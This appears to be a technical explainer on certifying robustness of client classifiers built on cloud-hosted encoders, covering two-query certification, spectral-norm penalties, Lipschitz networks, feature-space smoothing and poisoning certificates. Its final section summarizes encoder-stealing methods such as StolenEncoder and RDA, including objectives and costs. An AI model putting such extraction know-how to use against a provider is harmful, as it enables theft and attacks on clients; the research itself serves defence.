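The last figure is the true distance to the nearest input with a different label, at about (0.29, 0.82). At that point the feature vector has moved by 1.41, well beyond R_F. The label does not change sooner because most of the movement is in the first feature, while the classifier is most sensitive when both features change equally.

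The better radii require the server to disclose more. The table also gives the size of each message for the encoder that Qu and colleagues tested, which turns 3,072 pixel values into 256 features.

| What the server returns | Certified radius in the example | What it discloses about the encoder in the example | Numbers sent for the tested encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| R from the algorithm | 0.514 | One overall sensitivity, 2.062 | 1 |
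| R from an exact solution | 0.530 | The largest sensitivity, 2 | 1 |
| A range for each feature | 0.600 | Each feature's sensitivity, 2 and 0.5 | 512 per trial radius |
| Linear bounds | 0.728 | The whole encoder | 1.6 million per trial radius |

The tested encoder has about 550,000 parameters, so its linear bounds for a single photograph would contain nearly three times as many numbers as the encoder itself. They would not hand over a nonlinear encoder all at once, but they would describe it closely around that photograph. (The linear encoder in the example has no real secrets, since the feature vectors of two suitable photographs are enough to reconstruct it.)

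The clinic could instead send its weights (1, 1) and its threshold to the server, which would calculate 0.728 and return only that number, but the provider would then have the clinic's classifier. Sending R_F reveals only one number about g for each photograph. When the two sides exchange plain messages, one of them must reveal more to get a tighter certificate. Cryptographic protocols can avoid this by letting two parties compute a result together while keeping their inputs hidden, and Song and colleagues have built one for bound propagation.

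The ranges would also help only some clients. A clinic that uses bound propagation can start its calculation from a range for each feature. A clinic that uses Gaussian smoothing knows only that its label is stable within a ball around v. To use the ranges, it would have to check that the ball contains every combination of feature values they allow. The server already runs this test, and the radius would again be 0.514. A single radius is less precise, but it works with every certification method, as the design intended.

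### How much the split costs in practice

Qu and colleagues pre-trained an encoder on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs, and then trained classifiers on its feature vectors for three other data sets. They compared the two-query service with the white-box case, in which the client holds the encoder. A white-box client can run CROWN through both networks at once, or add noise to the photographs and fine-tune the encoder along with the classifier. The table gives the ACR.

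| Data set | Two-query, CROWN | White-box, CROWN | Two-query, smoothing | White-box, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.138 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.188 |
| SVHN | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.302 |
| STL10 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.143 | 0.151 |

The two-query service achieved 88% to 95% of the white-box ACR. With smoothing, the server took 1.05 seconds per test photograph, compared with about 73 seconds for a features-only service.

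The CROWN columns show most clearly how much the split reduces the certified radius, because both use the same certification method. The loss is 10% to 12%, which is less than the 29% in the two-pixel example and far less than the factor of 16 possible with 256 features. One possible reason is that this encoder's features tend to respond to the same changes. Another is that white-box CROWN is itself loose, so its radius is also well below the true one. Qu and colleagues treat the white-box results as the upper limit for a client, but a client with the weights could use a stronger verifier than CROWN, which might widen the gap.

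The smoothing columns are harder to interpret. The white-box client adds noise to the pixels and adjusts the encoder to handle it, whereas the two-query client adds noise to the features and leaves the encoder unchanged. The difference in ACR is therefore not due only to the loss from converting one radius into another.

The comparison with a features-only service has the same difficulty. On CIFAR-10, the features-only service had an ACR of 0.157 and the two-query service 0.171, but the two-query service also used a different encoder, which the provider had pre-trained with a penalty for magnifying small changes. Each figure is also the best of five noise levels, and at the default level the two-query service scored 0.153. The radii are thus about the same size, and the main gain is that the client needs two queries instead of 100,000. A client that wants a deterministic certificate gains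 more, because a features-only service cannot provide one. On STL10, however, such a client has to accept smaller radii, with an ACR of 0.090 from CROWN against 0.134 from smoothing through a features-only service.

The two-query service looks somewhat better when measured by certified accuracy. It scores higher than the features-only service when the perturbation is small, and the difference shrinks as the perturbation grows.

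Results were similar when Qu and colleagues pre-trained the encoder on STL10 instead, with an ACR of 0.173 on CIFAR-10 and 0.278 on SVHN. With the same encoder, the ACR was only 0.033 when the client's task was Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 labels instead of ten, but this was still twice what the features-only service achieved.

### How small the numbers are

All of these image results come from encoders with four convolutional layers, the same small design used in the features-only tests. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues certified with a diffusion denoiser has more than 500 times as many parameters.

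The radii are also small. An ACR of 0.171 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values comes to 0.8 of a grey level out of 255 per value. This is the ℓ∞ version of the radius, which limits the largest change to any single value instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change. An ordinary image file cannot store a change of less than one level, so a photograph with this radius has no guarantee against an attacker who shifts every value by one level.

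The guarantee covers changes to parts of the image. At a radius of 0.171, it holds even if an attacker shifts any 1,901 of the 3,072 values by one level each, or a single value by 43 levels. For the clinic, this might rule out an attack that slightly alters a few pixels, but not one that adds a faint pattern over the whole photograph.

The size of the client's images also affects the ACR. With CROWN, the ACR rose from 0.138 to 0.303 when Qu and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64 by 64 before sending them, and fell to 0.082 when they shrank the images to 16 by 16. ACRs from different image sizes cannot be compared directly, because a larger image has more values over which an attacker can spread a change. A 64 by 64 image has four times as many as a 32 by 32 one. The ℓ∞ radius varies much less and is about 0.8 of a grey level at 16 by 16, 0.6 at 32 by 32 and 0.7 at 64 by 64.

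### Text instead of images

The same exchange works for text if changes to the input are measured differently. An attacker might replace words in a review with synonyms so that a classifier labels a negative review as positive. The input-space radius is the number of words an attacker can replace without changing the label. Text feature vectors are also lists of numbers, so R_F and the proof stay the same.

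The server needs a version of CROWN that bounds each feature over all permitted replacements of up to r words, which other researchers had already developed. The binary search runs over whole numbers, starting from an upper limit of ten words.

Qu and colleagues tested this with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They trained it on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and used it as the encoder for a client that classifies longer reviews from IMDB. The client used logistic regression as its classifier and certified it with CROWN. The ACR was 2.517 substituted words, again with two queries per text.

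That is a modest guarantee for reviews that often exceed a hundred words. It covers only replacements from a fixed list of synonyms, so it does not protect against an attacker who adds a sentence or deletes a "not". Qu and colleagues give no white-box or features-only result for text, so it is unknown how much the split weakens the guarantee there.

### Larger encoders

No one appears to have published a two-query service for an encoder of commercial size. The server's algorithm would be hard to scale up because CROWN's computation can grow with the cube of the number of neurons per layer. Going from 32-by-32 to 224-by-224 images multiplies the neurons in each convolutional layer by 49, and the computation by up to 49³, or about 118,000, which would turn one second into about a day and a half. Software that exploits the structure of convolutions would do better than this worst case, but the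 bounds would still become looser as layers were added.

#### One constant for the whole encoder

A provider could avoid the calculation for each photograph by publishing one number, the encoder's *Lipschitz constant* K. K limits how much the encoder can magnify any change to any input, so that ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ K‖δ‖₂. The clinic could then calculate R = R_F/K itself, without a second query and without showing R_F to the provider. The proof of the combined guarantee would be the same as before.

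A useful K is hard to find. Multiplying the limits for the individual layers gives a valid constant, but it is usually so large that R is close to zero. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the exact constant as intractable for standard pre-trained classifiers and replaces it with an estimate made around each input. The certificates hold only if the estimate is at least as large as the true value, which nobody can check for these networks, so a clinic that relied on it would have a plausible but unproven radius.

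The alternative is to build the encoder so that K is known from the start. *LipNeXt* does this for image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. Its layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They also mix neighbouring parts of the image by shifting values sideways, which preserves length too. The activation function and the final pooling step cannot increase distances either, so the whole network has K = 1. If a provider offered such a network as an encoder, R would equal R_F, and the clinic could certify a photograph with one query.

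On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter version of LipNeXt was right on 57% of images and certifiably right on 41% at a radius of 0.14. A version trained for larger radii was right on 41% and certifiably right on 22% at a radius of 1. These guarantees are deterministic, and ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10. However, they are for complete classifiers, and nobody has shown how well a client's own classifier would do on the features. A provider would also have to train a new encoder rather than convert an existing one, because most large encoders use attention, for which there is no straightforward way to control the Lipschitz constant. The LipNeXt paper leaves training on captioned images, the usual method for general-purpose encoders such as CLIP, to future work.

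#### Averaging the encoder's output over noise

Smoothing can give an existing encoder a known Lipschitz constant. The server adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the photograph, runs the encoder on each and returns the average feature vector. If every feature vector has length 1 before averaging, the averaged encoder's constant is at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. With σ = 0.5, K is 1.6, so a clinic with R_F = 0.4 would get R = 0.25. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses this property to certify classifiers built on large image and graph encoders. However, the average becomes shorter when the feature vectors of the noisy copies differ, which tends to reduce R_F.

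The constant has to hold for every possible photograph, but some photographs are much more stable under noise than others. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, take this into account. They measure the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of the noisy copies and that of the clean photograph, average it, and rescale the result to a score S between 0 and 1. If the clinic's label is safe as long as the cosine similarity to the original vector stays above γ, the certified radius is

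R = σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2))

Here γ serves the same purpose as R_F in the two-query service. The clinic can calculate γ from its own classifier, at least if the classifier is linear or compares the feature vector with a set of reference vectors. S depends only on the encoder and the photograph, so a provider could return S with the averaged feature vector, and the clinic could calculate R without disclosing anything about its classifier.

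Xia and colleagues applied this to CLIP and two similar encoders, which are far larger than the one in the two-query experiments. With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.10 for CLIP and 0.13 for SigLIP 2, a similar encoder from Google. Adding a small denoiser in front of the encoder and a correction network behind it raised these figures to 0.46 and 0.51 without changing the encoders. The tests may overstate this improvement because they used photographs from the same 50 ImageNet classes used to train the added networks.

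A similarity of 0.5 is also a lenient requirement, since it allows the feature vector to turn by 60 degrees. Many classifiers would change their label at a smaller angle. With σ = 0.5 and S = 0.9, the radius is 0.30 if a similarity of 0.5 is enough to keep the label the same, but zero if the similarity must be at least 0.8.

The method also loses most of the saving in server time. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per photograph to estimate S, and a rigorous certificate would have to allow for sampling error in both S and the averaged vector. The clinic would upload only one photograph, but the server would do about as much work as for a features-only client with N = 10,000.

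## What must the provider do to the encoder so that clients get useful guarantees?

The two-query service returned useful radii only because Qu and colleagues had trained the encoder for it. When they pre-trained the same network in the ordinary way, the ACR of a client that classifies SVHN house numbers fell from 0.275 to 0.011. A radius of 0.011, spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, is a change of about a twentieth of one brightness level to each.

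The clinic cannot fix this itself, because its input-space radius is roughly its feature-space radius R_F divided by the most that the provider's encoder can magnify a change to the photograph. If R_F is 1.0, an encoder that can magnify changes up to 50 times gives a radius of 0.02, while one that can magnify them only up to 5 times gives a radius of 0.2.

The clinic can train its classifier g to increase R_F, but only within a limit. If two photographs with different labels have feature vectors a distance d apart, at least one of them has an R_F of d/2 or less, whatever classifier the clinic uses. Both d and the magnification depend on the encoder.

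### A penalty on magnification

A provider can limit the magnification layer by layer. The *spectral norm* of a layer's weight matrix W, written ‖W‖ₛ, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. Changing the photograph from x to x + δ changes the first layer's weighted sums by W₁δ, because the constants cancel, and the length of W₁δ is at most ‖W₁‖ₛ · ‖δ‖₂. The ReLU never moves two values further apart than they already were. The second layer therefore receives a change no longer than ‖W₁‖ₛ · ‖δ‖₂ and lengthens it by a factor of at most ‖W₂‖ₛ. Repeating the argument for all n layers gives

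‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖ₛ · ‖W₂‖ₛ · … · ‖Wₙ‖ₛ · ‖δ‖₂

The provider can compute the product of the norms from the weights alone, without the photograph or δ. Because the norms multiply, a small reduction in each layer can greatly reduce the product. In an encoder with five layers, the product is 32 if every norm is 2, and about 7.6 if every norm is 1.5.

Qu and colleagues add the product to the quantity that pre-training minimizes:

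average pre-training loss + λ · (product of the spectral norms)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Qu and colleagues use 0.00075 by default. The pre-training loss comes from MoCo, a method that needs no labels. It crops, flips and recolours each image in two different ways, and trains the encoder to give the two versions similar feature vectors and different images dissimilar ones. Qu and colleagues estimate the norms with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most.

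The product can greatly overstate the true magnification. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, although the two layers together leave every vector unchanged. The server therefore still runs CROWN to answer clients instead of using the product, so a poor estimate of the norms during training cannot make a certificate false.

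The table gives the ACR of clients of the two-query service, for six ways of pre-training the encoder on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Pre-training | SVHN, CROWN | SVHN, smoothing | CIFAR-10, smoothing | STL10, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| RoCL (trained against attacks) | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| MoCo with the penalty | 0.258 | 0.275 | 0.171 | 0.143 |
| With labels | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
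| With labels, against attacks | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| With labels and the penalty | 0.268 | 0.292 | 0.172 | 0.114 |

On SVHN, the penalty multiplied the ACR of smoothing clients by 25. The penalty may change the size of the feature vectors, and a smoothing client's ACR depends on whether the noise levels tried suit that size. The CROWN column is a useful check because CROWN uses no noise, and its results show the same gap.

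An ordinary encoder can still support good certificates if the client smooths the photograph itself. The features-only clients described earlier used MoCo without the penalty and reached an ACR of 0.226 on SVHN, twenty times the 0.011 in the table. A provider that added the second query to an existing encoder without retraining it would save its clients many queries but give them almost no robustness.

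### Why training against attacks did not help

RoCL (Robust Contrastive Learning) adds attacks to self-supervised pre-training. For each training image, it searches for a small change that disrupts the encoder's output as much as possible, using projected gradient descent (PGD), a series of small steps that each increase the loss. It then trains the encoder to give the altered image a similar feature vector. This raised the ACR on SVHN only from 0.011 to 0.014. Qu and colleagues explain that such methods aim for empirical rather than certifiable robustness.

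*LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy at a given radius is never higher than the true accuracy under the worst attack of that size, which is never higher than the accuracy measured against attacks that have been tried. Training against attacks raises the measured accuracy and perhaps the true accuracy, but it does not necessarily raise the certified accuracy.

An encoder can be stable and still get a poor certificate. Suppose two neurons both compute h = ReLU(z), and a feature is 100 times the first minus 99 times the second. The feature always equals ReLU(z), so if z can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, it never exceeds 1. But CROWN bounds the two neurons separately. It replaces the first with its upper line, 0.5(z + 1), and the second with its lower line, z. This gives an upper bound of 50(z + 1) − 99z = 50 − 49z, which reaches 99 at z = −1.

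PGD would find no weakness in this feature, so training against attacks would leave the weights of 100 and −99 in place. The spectral-norm penalty would reduce them. Qu and colleagues compare the encoders only by their certified radii, so it is unclear how much of RoCL's poor result comes from loose bounds of this kind and how much from real fragility.

The provider can use less computation by testing the encoder's sensitivity with random noise during training. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the training images and penalizes the encoder whenever its output moves more than L times as far as the input did. If that limit held everywhere near an image, L would serve as the encoder's Lipschitz constant there. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best model kept about 53% accuracy when PGD could shift each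 pixel by up to a fifth of the brightness range, while models trained without the penalty failed almost completely.

Random noise can miss the direction in which the encoder is most sensitive, so Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical. A provider could train an encoder with their method and then certify it with CROWN. The certificates would be valid, but the RoCL result gives reason to doubt they would be large.

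### What the penalty costs in accuracy

The penalty makes the encoder less sensitive to every change, including the differences that separate one label from another. An encoder that gave every photograph the same vector would have a magnification of zero but be useless. On CIFAR-10, Qu and colleagues found that a larger λ lowers accuracy on unaltered images but makes certified accuracy fall more slowly as the perturbation grows. The ACR rises with λ, then falls. They show this only as curves, so it is hard to say by how many points the default setting lowers accuracy.

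Making an existing encoder robust can substantially reduce its accuracy on clean inputs. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites Gen-AF, a fine-tuning method that raised accuracy under attack from 36% to 62% but lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 82% to 69%. The paper's own method largely avoids this loss by adding another encoder trained only on clean data, but it requires the original encoder's weights and produces no certificates.

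Rescaling the output does not avoid the trade-off. If the provider halves every feature, the magnification halves, but so do the distances between feature vectors. The clinic's R_F therefore halves too, so the input-space radius stays the same.

The provider also has to choose one λ for all the encoder's clients. The clinic might accept a few more errors in exchange for protection against tampering, while a client that sorts holiday photographs might not. The provider could run several encoders with different settings, but each would need its own pre-training, and clients who switched would have to retrain their classifiers.

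### Encoders with a built-in bound

The penalty encourages a small magnification but does not fix its value. A stricter approach is to fix the encoder's Lipschitz constant in advance, as *LipNeXt* does. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks, warns that a better estimate of the constant is not enough to produce large certificates, because training must also push the decision boundary away from the inputs. In a cloud service, the provider and the client share this task, since the provider determines how far apart the feature vectors lie and the client chooses the boundary between them.

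The spectral-norm product can be loose because a later layer may shrink what an earlier one stretched. LipNeXt avoids this by using orthogonal matrices, which do not stretch their inputs. Earlier networks of this type mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer, and enlarging them soon stopped helping. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to one billion parameters, however, raised its accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes from 41% to 52%, and its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 23% to 30%.

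A 512-million-parameter version of LipNeXt, trained with extra images from a diffusion model, labelled 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 82% at a radius of 0.14, 69% at 0.28 and 56% at 0.42, so its ACR was at least 0.29. Qu and colleagues' best ACR on CIFAR-10, even with full access to the encoder, was 0.188. The comparison favours LipNeXt, which has about 900 times as many parameters and was trained directly on CIFAR-10, whereas their encoder was trained on other images.

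The provider could turn such a network into an encoder by removing the final classification layer, but d, the distance between vectors with different labels, might be too small for a client's classes. LipNeXt's training separates the classes in its training data, but it might leave the vectors for two kinds of mole, which it wasn't trained to distinguish, close together. The experiments by Qu and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because their penalized encoder was trained on everyday photographs and still worked for house numbers, but they used a different design on a much smaller scale.

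The provider would again have to choose one trade-off between accuracy and certified radius for all its clients. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt model trained for large radii was 16 points less accurate than the one trained for small radii.

An encoder with a known Lipschitz constant would also help clients whose certificates currently depend on an estimate of it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) certifies a classifier assuming that a pre-trained encoder's feature vectors form roughly Gaussian clusters. Turning the result into a guarantee about the original input requires the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which the user has to estimate.

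### Smoothing an existing encoder

Providers of large encoders may not want to train new ones. *Feature-Space Smoothing*, which Xia and colleagues released in January 2026 and later revised, keeps the encoder's weights unchanged and averages its output over noise.

Two earlier methods were similar. In 2021, Kumar and Goldstein introduced center smoothing for models whose outputs are not labels. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, returns a point near the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the outputs, and bounds how far this point can move when the input changes by a given amount. In 2022, Pautov and colleagues studied smoothed embeddings, the noise-averaged feature vectors described earlier, and proved that their Lipschitz constant is at most √(2/π)/σ.

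Xia and colleagues get a stronger result for stable photographs by using each photograph's score S, which is (1 + c)/2 if the noisy copies have an average cosine similarity of c to the clean photograph. Let f̂(x) be the average of the noisy copies' feature vectors, each scaled to length 1. The theorem concerns any change δ of length at most ε, provided that ε/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(S):

cos(f̂(x + δ), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

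The proof resembles the one for smoothed classifiers. Each possible photograph gets a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to x, based on the dot product of its vector with the fixed clean vector f(x). When the server averages any score in this range over Gaussian noise, changing the photograph by δ changes Φ⁻¹ of the average by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. This gives a lower bound on the altered photograph's average score. The average score determines the dot product of f̂(x + δ) with f(x), because the average of dot products with a fixed vector equals the dot product of the average with that vector. Since f̂ is never longer than 1, dividing by its length to get the cosine cannot decrease a positive dot product.

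Suppose that S = 0.95 and σ = 0.25. The noisy copies then have an average similarity of 0.90 to the clean photograph. The theorem guarantees a similarity of at least 0.79 for changes of size 0.1 and 0.60 for changes of size 0.2. It keeps the similarity above 0.5 up to a radius of

0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)) = 0.25 × (1.645 − 0.674) = 0.243

The general Lipschitz constant for smoothed embeddings is 3.2 at this noise level. If the similarity starts at 0.90, this constant guarantees that it stays at or above 0.5 only up to a radius of 0.125.

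Allowing for sampling error in S makes the radius smaller. With 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, lowers S from 0.95 to 0.931 and the radius from 0.243 to 0.203. Xia and colleagues describe such a correction for the ordinary randomized smoothing in their comparison, but not for their own score.

### Adding a denoiser and a feature mapper

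Most large encoders were not trained on Gaussian noise, so their scores are low. Xia and colleagues raise the scores by adding two small networks around the frozen encoder.

The *denoiser* cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the encoder. It has about 10 million parameters and is trained both to reproduce the clean image and to make the encoder's output match the clean image's feature vector. The *feature mapper* then adds a correction to the encoder's output. It is trained to move that output closer to the clean feature vector while keeping each feature's mean and spread the same, and its training penalizes any correction when there is no noise.

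The theorem still holds, because the three networks together form another encoder. Training the denoiser requires gradients through the encoder, so only someone with the encoder's weights can do it, which for a commercial service means the provider. One practical advantage over new pre-training is that clients might be able to keep their existing classifiers, because the added networks are meant to reproduce the original encoder's vectors.

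The next table gives the average radius within which the similarity provably stays at least 0.5. EVA-CLIP, like SigLIP 2, is a CLIP-style encoder trained on images and text.

| Encoder | σ = 0.25, alone | σ = 0.25, with both networks | σ = 0.5, alone | σ = 0.5, with both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

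With the added networks, doubling the noise raised the average radius of all three encoders by about half or more. Without them, more noise did not reliably help, and it nearly eliminated the guarantee for EVA-CLIP.

The true radii are probably much larger than the certified ones. At σ = 0.5, fewer than 1% of photographs had a certified radius of 0.75 with CLIP and both networks. Yet when Xia and colleagues attacked this version with full access to its weights, changes of size 1 never pushed the similarity below 0.5, and changes of size 2 did so for only 2% of photographs.

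### From similarity to a label

A client cares about its label, so it has to work out how much similarity the label needs. Suppose the clinic stores one reference vector of length 1 for "refer" and another for "leave", and assigns each photograph to the more similar one. Let a₁ be the clean photograph's similarity to the winning reference vector, a₂ its similarity to the other, and ρ the similarity between the two reference vectors. The label cannot change as long as the cosine similarity to the clean feature vector stays above

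γ = √(1 − (a₁ − a₂)² / (2(1 − ρ)))

γ is the similarity between the clean vector and the nearest point where the two labels tie. With more than two labels, the client computes γ for each rival label and uses the largest. As before, the certified radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)).

Suppose two photographs both have S = 0.95 and σ = 0.25, and ρ = −0.2. The first has similarities of 0.9 to "refer" and −0.3 to "leave", so its γ is 0.63 and its certified radius is 0.19. The second has similarities of 0.7 and 0.1. The decision still looks clear, but γ is 0.92. Even without an attack, the theorem guarantees a similarity of only 0.90, which is below γ, so this photograph gets no certificate.

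Other classifiers can also use the score if the client scales every feature vector to length 1 before classifying it. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of γ are √(2 − 2γ) apart, so a client that knows its R_F at the clean vector can set γ = 1 − R_F²/2. With S = 0.95, the client needs R_F above 0.45 to get any certificate.

#### One number for every client

In this arrangement, the server does all the sampling and returns the clean feature vector, the averaged one and S. The clinic needs the clean vector to calculate γ and the averaged vector for its routine prediction.

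Because S does not depend on anyone's classifier, the clinic can add a third label or retrain g and then recertify all its old photographs without another query. A research group studying the same photographs for a different purpose could use the same scores. The two-query service, by contrast, requires a new query for each new R_F.

For everyday predictions, the server could use far fewer copies. Xia and colleagues tested smoothing with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and found that averaging over eight copies increased the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. But the theorem applies only to the exact average, so a prediction from eight copies would not have the full guarantee.

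#### How large are the label radii?

Xia and colleagues report strong results for classification. They trained a small classifier for 50 ImageNet classes on each encoder, with the denoiser and mapper in place and σ = 0.5.

| Encoder | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Average radius | Average radius, ordinary randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
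| CLIP | 96% | 87% | 73% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | 98% | 91% | 81% | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| EVA-CLIP | 97% | 86% | 71% | 0.91 | 0.83 |

A service that returns one score for all clients could not produce these figures. With SigLIP 2, 64% of the photographs had a certified radius of 1.00, which at σ = 0.5 requires a score S of at least 0.977 for any classifier. A photograph with that score would also keep a similarity of 0.5 up to a radius of 0.66. At least 64% of the photographs should therefore have reached 0.66 in the earlier test, but only 19% reached even 0.625.

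The explanation appears to be that the classifier first turns the encoder's vector into a new vector, and that Xia and colleagues computed S on the new one. In a cloud service, that part of the classifier belongs to the client. The server would have to hold it or return the feature vectors of all 10,000 noisy copies so that the client could compute its own score. If the server returned the vectors, the client would still upload only one photograph, but it could just as well count labels and use ordinary randomized smoothing, which gave similar radii.

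Their test on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs, is closer to the one-number service because it uses the encoder's own vectors. The task is to find the right caption for each photograph by cosine similarity. With SigLIP 2, the top caption was right for 68% of photographs without smoothing and 65% with smoothing at σ = 0.125. It was certifiably right at a radius of 0.125 for 32% of photographs. The corresponding figures for CLIP were 56%, 52% and 20%. The average radius was largest at σ = 0.25, reaching 0.14 for SigLIP 2 and 0.10 for CLIP.

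Caption search is a hard case because some wrong captions nearly always resemble the right one, which pushes γ close to 1. A clinic with two labels has fewer wrong answers that resemble the right one. Its radii would depend on how far apart the encoder places the two kinds of mole, which the provider again controls.

### Protecting the client's own examples

A client with few labelled photographs is also vulnerable to poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the photographs to change the classifier itself. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* introduced *LeFCert* in October 2025 to certify classifiers built on CLIP features against poisoning.

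For each class, LeFCert measures the distances from a new photograph's feature vector to those of the labelled examples, drops the largest and smallest distances, and adds up the rest. An attacker who controls two examples can then shift the remaining part of the sorted list by at most two places, which limits the effect on the total. The method also compares the photograph with a text description of each class, and weights the text by how well the examples match it. LeFCert certifies a prediction if no division of the altered examples among the classes could make another class win.

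On Tiered-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet for testing classifiers with few examples, LeFCert reached 92% certified accuracy against an attacker who could replace any three examples. An earlier method that does not use the text descriptions reached 70%. A client can run this version of LeFCert using only feature vectors from the service, as long as the provider also encodes text.

Another version assumes that the attacker can make only small changes to each example. It requires the provider to smooth the encoder, which limits how far each feature vector can move. With a diffusion denoiser in front of the encoder, this version certified 48% of predictions on Tiered-ImageNet against seven altered examples, while earlier methods certified none. Neither version gives a certified radius for the new photograph, since both assume that the attacker does not change it.

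## What do the service's answers reveal about the encoder?

A service cannot keep its encoder completely secret, because a useful feature vector must carry information about how the encoder treats the photograph. A clinic that sends 3,000 training photographs to the small encoder Qu and colleagues tested gets back 768,000 numbers, more than the encoder's 550,000 parameters. Recovering the weights from these numbers is hard, but an attacker only needs another network that returns nearly the same vectors.

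### Training a copy

To steal an encoder, a thief sends unlabelled images to the service, stores the feature vectors and trains a new network to return the same ones. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, did this by minimizing the average over all images of

d(f(x), f′(x)) + κ · d(f(x), f′(A(x)))

Here f′ is the copy, d is a distance between feature vectors, κ is a weight, and A flips or recolours the image at random. The second term provides extra training examples without extra queries. An encoder trained with a method such as MoCo gives the original image and its altered version similar vectors, so the thief can reuse the original's stored vector for the altered version.

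Liu and colleagues copied CLIP using 113,000 images and 54 hours on one GPU, whereas OpenAI used 400 million images and 432 hours on 592 GPUs to train the original. On four fairly simple tasks, classifiers built on the copy reached at least 93% of the accuracy of classifiers built on CLIP. Copying Clarifai's paid encoder cost $16, while training and testing four classifiers through Clarifai's service cost $931.60. An honest customer can therefore easily buy far more queries than a thief needs.

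Later attacks extracted more information from each query. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (RDA; Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) queries the service with several altered versions of each image and trains the copy to match the average of the returned vectors. The training also pushes the copy's vector for one image away from the averages for other images. The table compares attacks on a small encoder, all using the same 2,500 images. The last column is the copy's accuracy divided by the original's, averaged over seven tasks.

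| Attack | Queries | Share of the original's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching vectors only | 2,500 | 64% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 82% |
| RDA, one version per image | 2,500 | 90% |
| Cont-Steal, an earlier attack | 250,000 | 89% |
| RDA, ten versions per image | 25,000 | 94% |

The copies do worse on fine distinctions. In a separate test with 200 bird species, RDA kept only 57% of the original's accuracy, so a copy might be less useful for telling moles apart than these averages suggest.

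Attacks now cover other kinds of encoder. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) copied an encoder for graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers and their citations. Training the copy to match the returned vectors took 0.07% of the original training time, and its average accuracy was only 0.0015 lower than the original's. The attacker had unlimited queries and the public graphs used in pre-training, but not the private captions that went with them. For text, *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) cites work showing that sentence encoders are easy to steal through a service that returns only vectors.

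A copy can also harm the provider's clients. Ren, Liang and colleagues point out in *BESA* (2025) that a thief can compute gradients on the copy and use them to craft adversarial examples for the original. Certificates remain valid, but the copy makes it easier to find a successful attack just outside the certified radius.

### Does the second query make stealing easier?

The two-query service lets someone trying to steal the encoder request a radius as well as features. Qu and colleagues argue that this probably does not make the encoder easier to steal, because an attacker could obtain a radius anyway by making many feature queries. To see how far this is true, let B(r) be the server's upper bound on how far a change of size r can move a particular photograph's feature vector. When the client sends R_F, the server returns the radius R at which B reaches R_F, up to rounding in its binary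 search. Each answer therefore gives one point on the curve B. A client can trace out the whole curve by sending the same photograph with R_F = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on.

The argument holds if r is too small to switch any ReLU on or off. The encoder then acts as a linear function, so the curve is a straight line. Its slope is the encoder's overall sensitivity at that photograph, which was 2.062 in the earlier two-pixel example. A thief can estimate this slope from features alone by making small random changes to the photograph and measuring how far the vector moves.

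At larger r, some ReLUs might switch, and CROWN's bounds are no longer exact. The curve then depends on the weights as well as on the encoder's outputs, as in the earlier example of a feature computed from two identical neurons with weights of 100 and −99. Two encoders can therefore return identical vectors for every photograph but different radii, so feature queries alone cannot always reproduce the server's answers. The difference might help someone trying to reconstruct the weights, but it does not help a thief who only wants a working copy.

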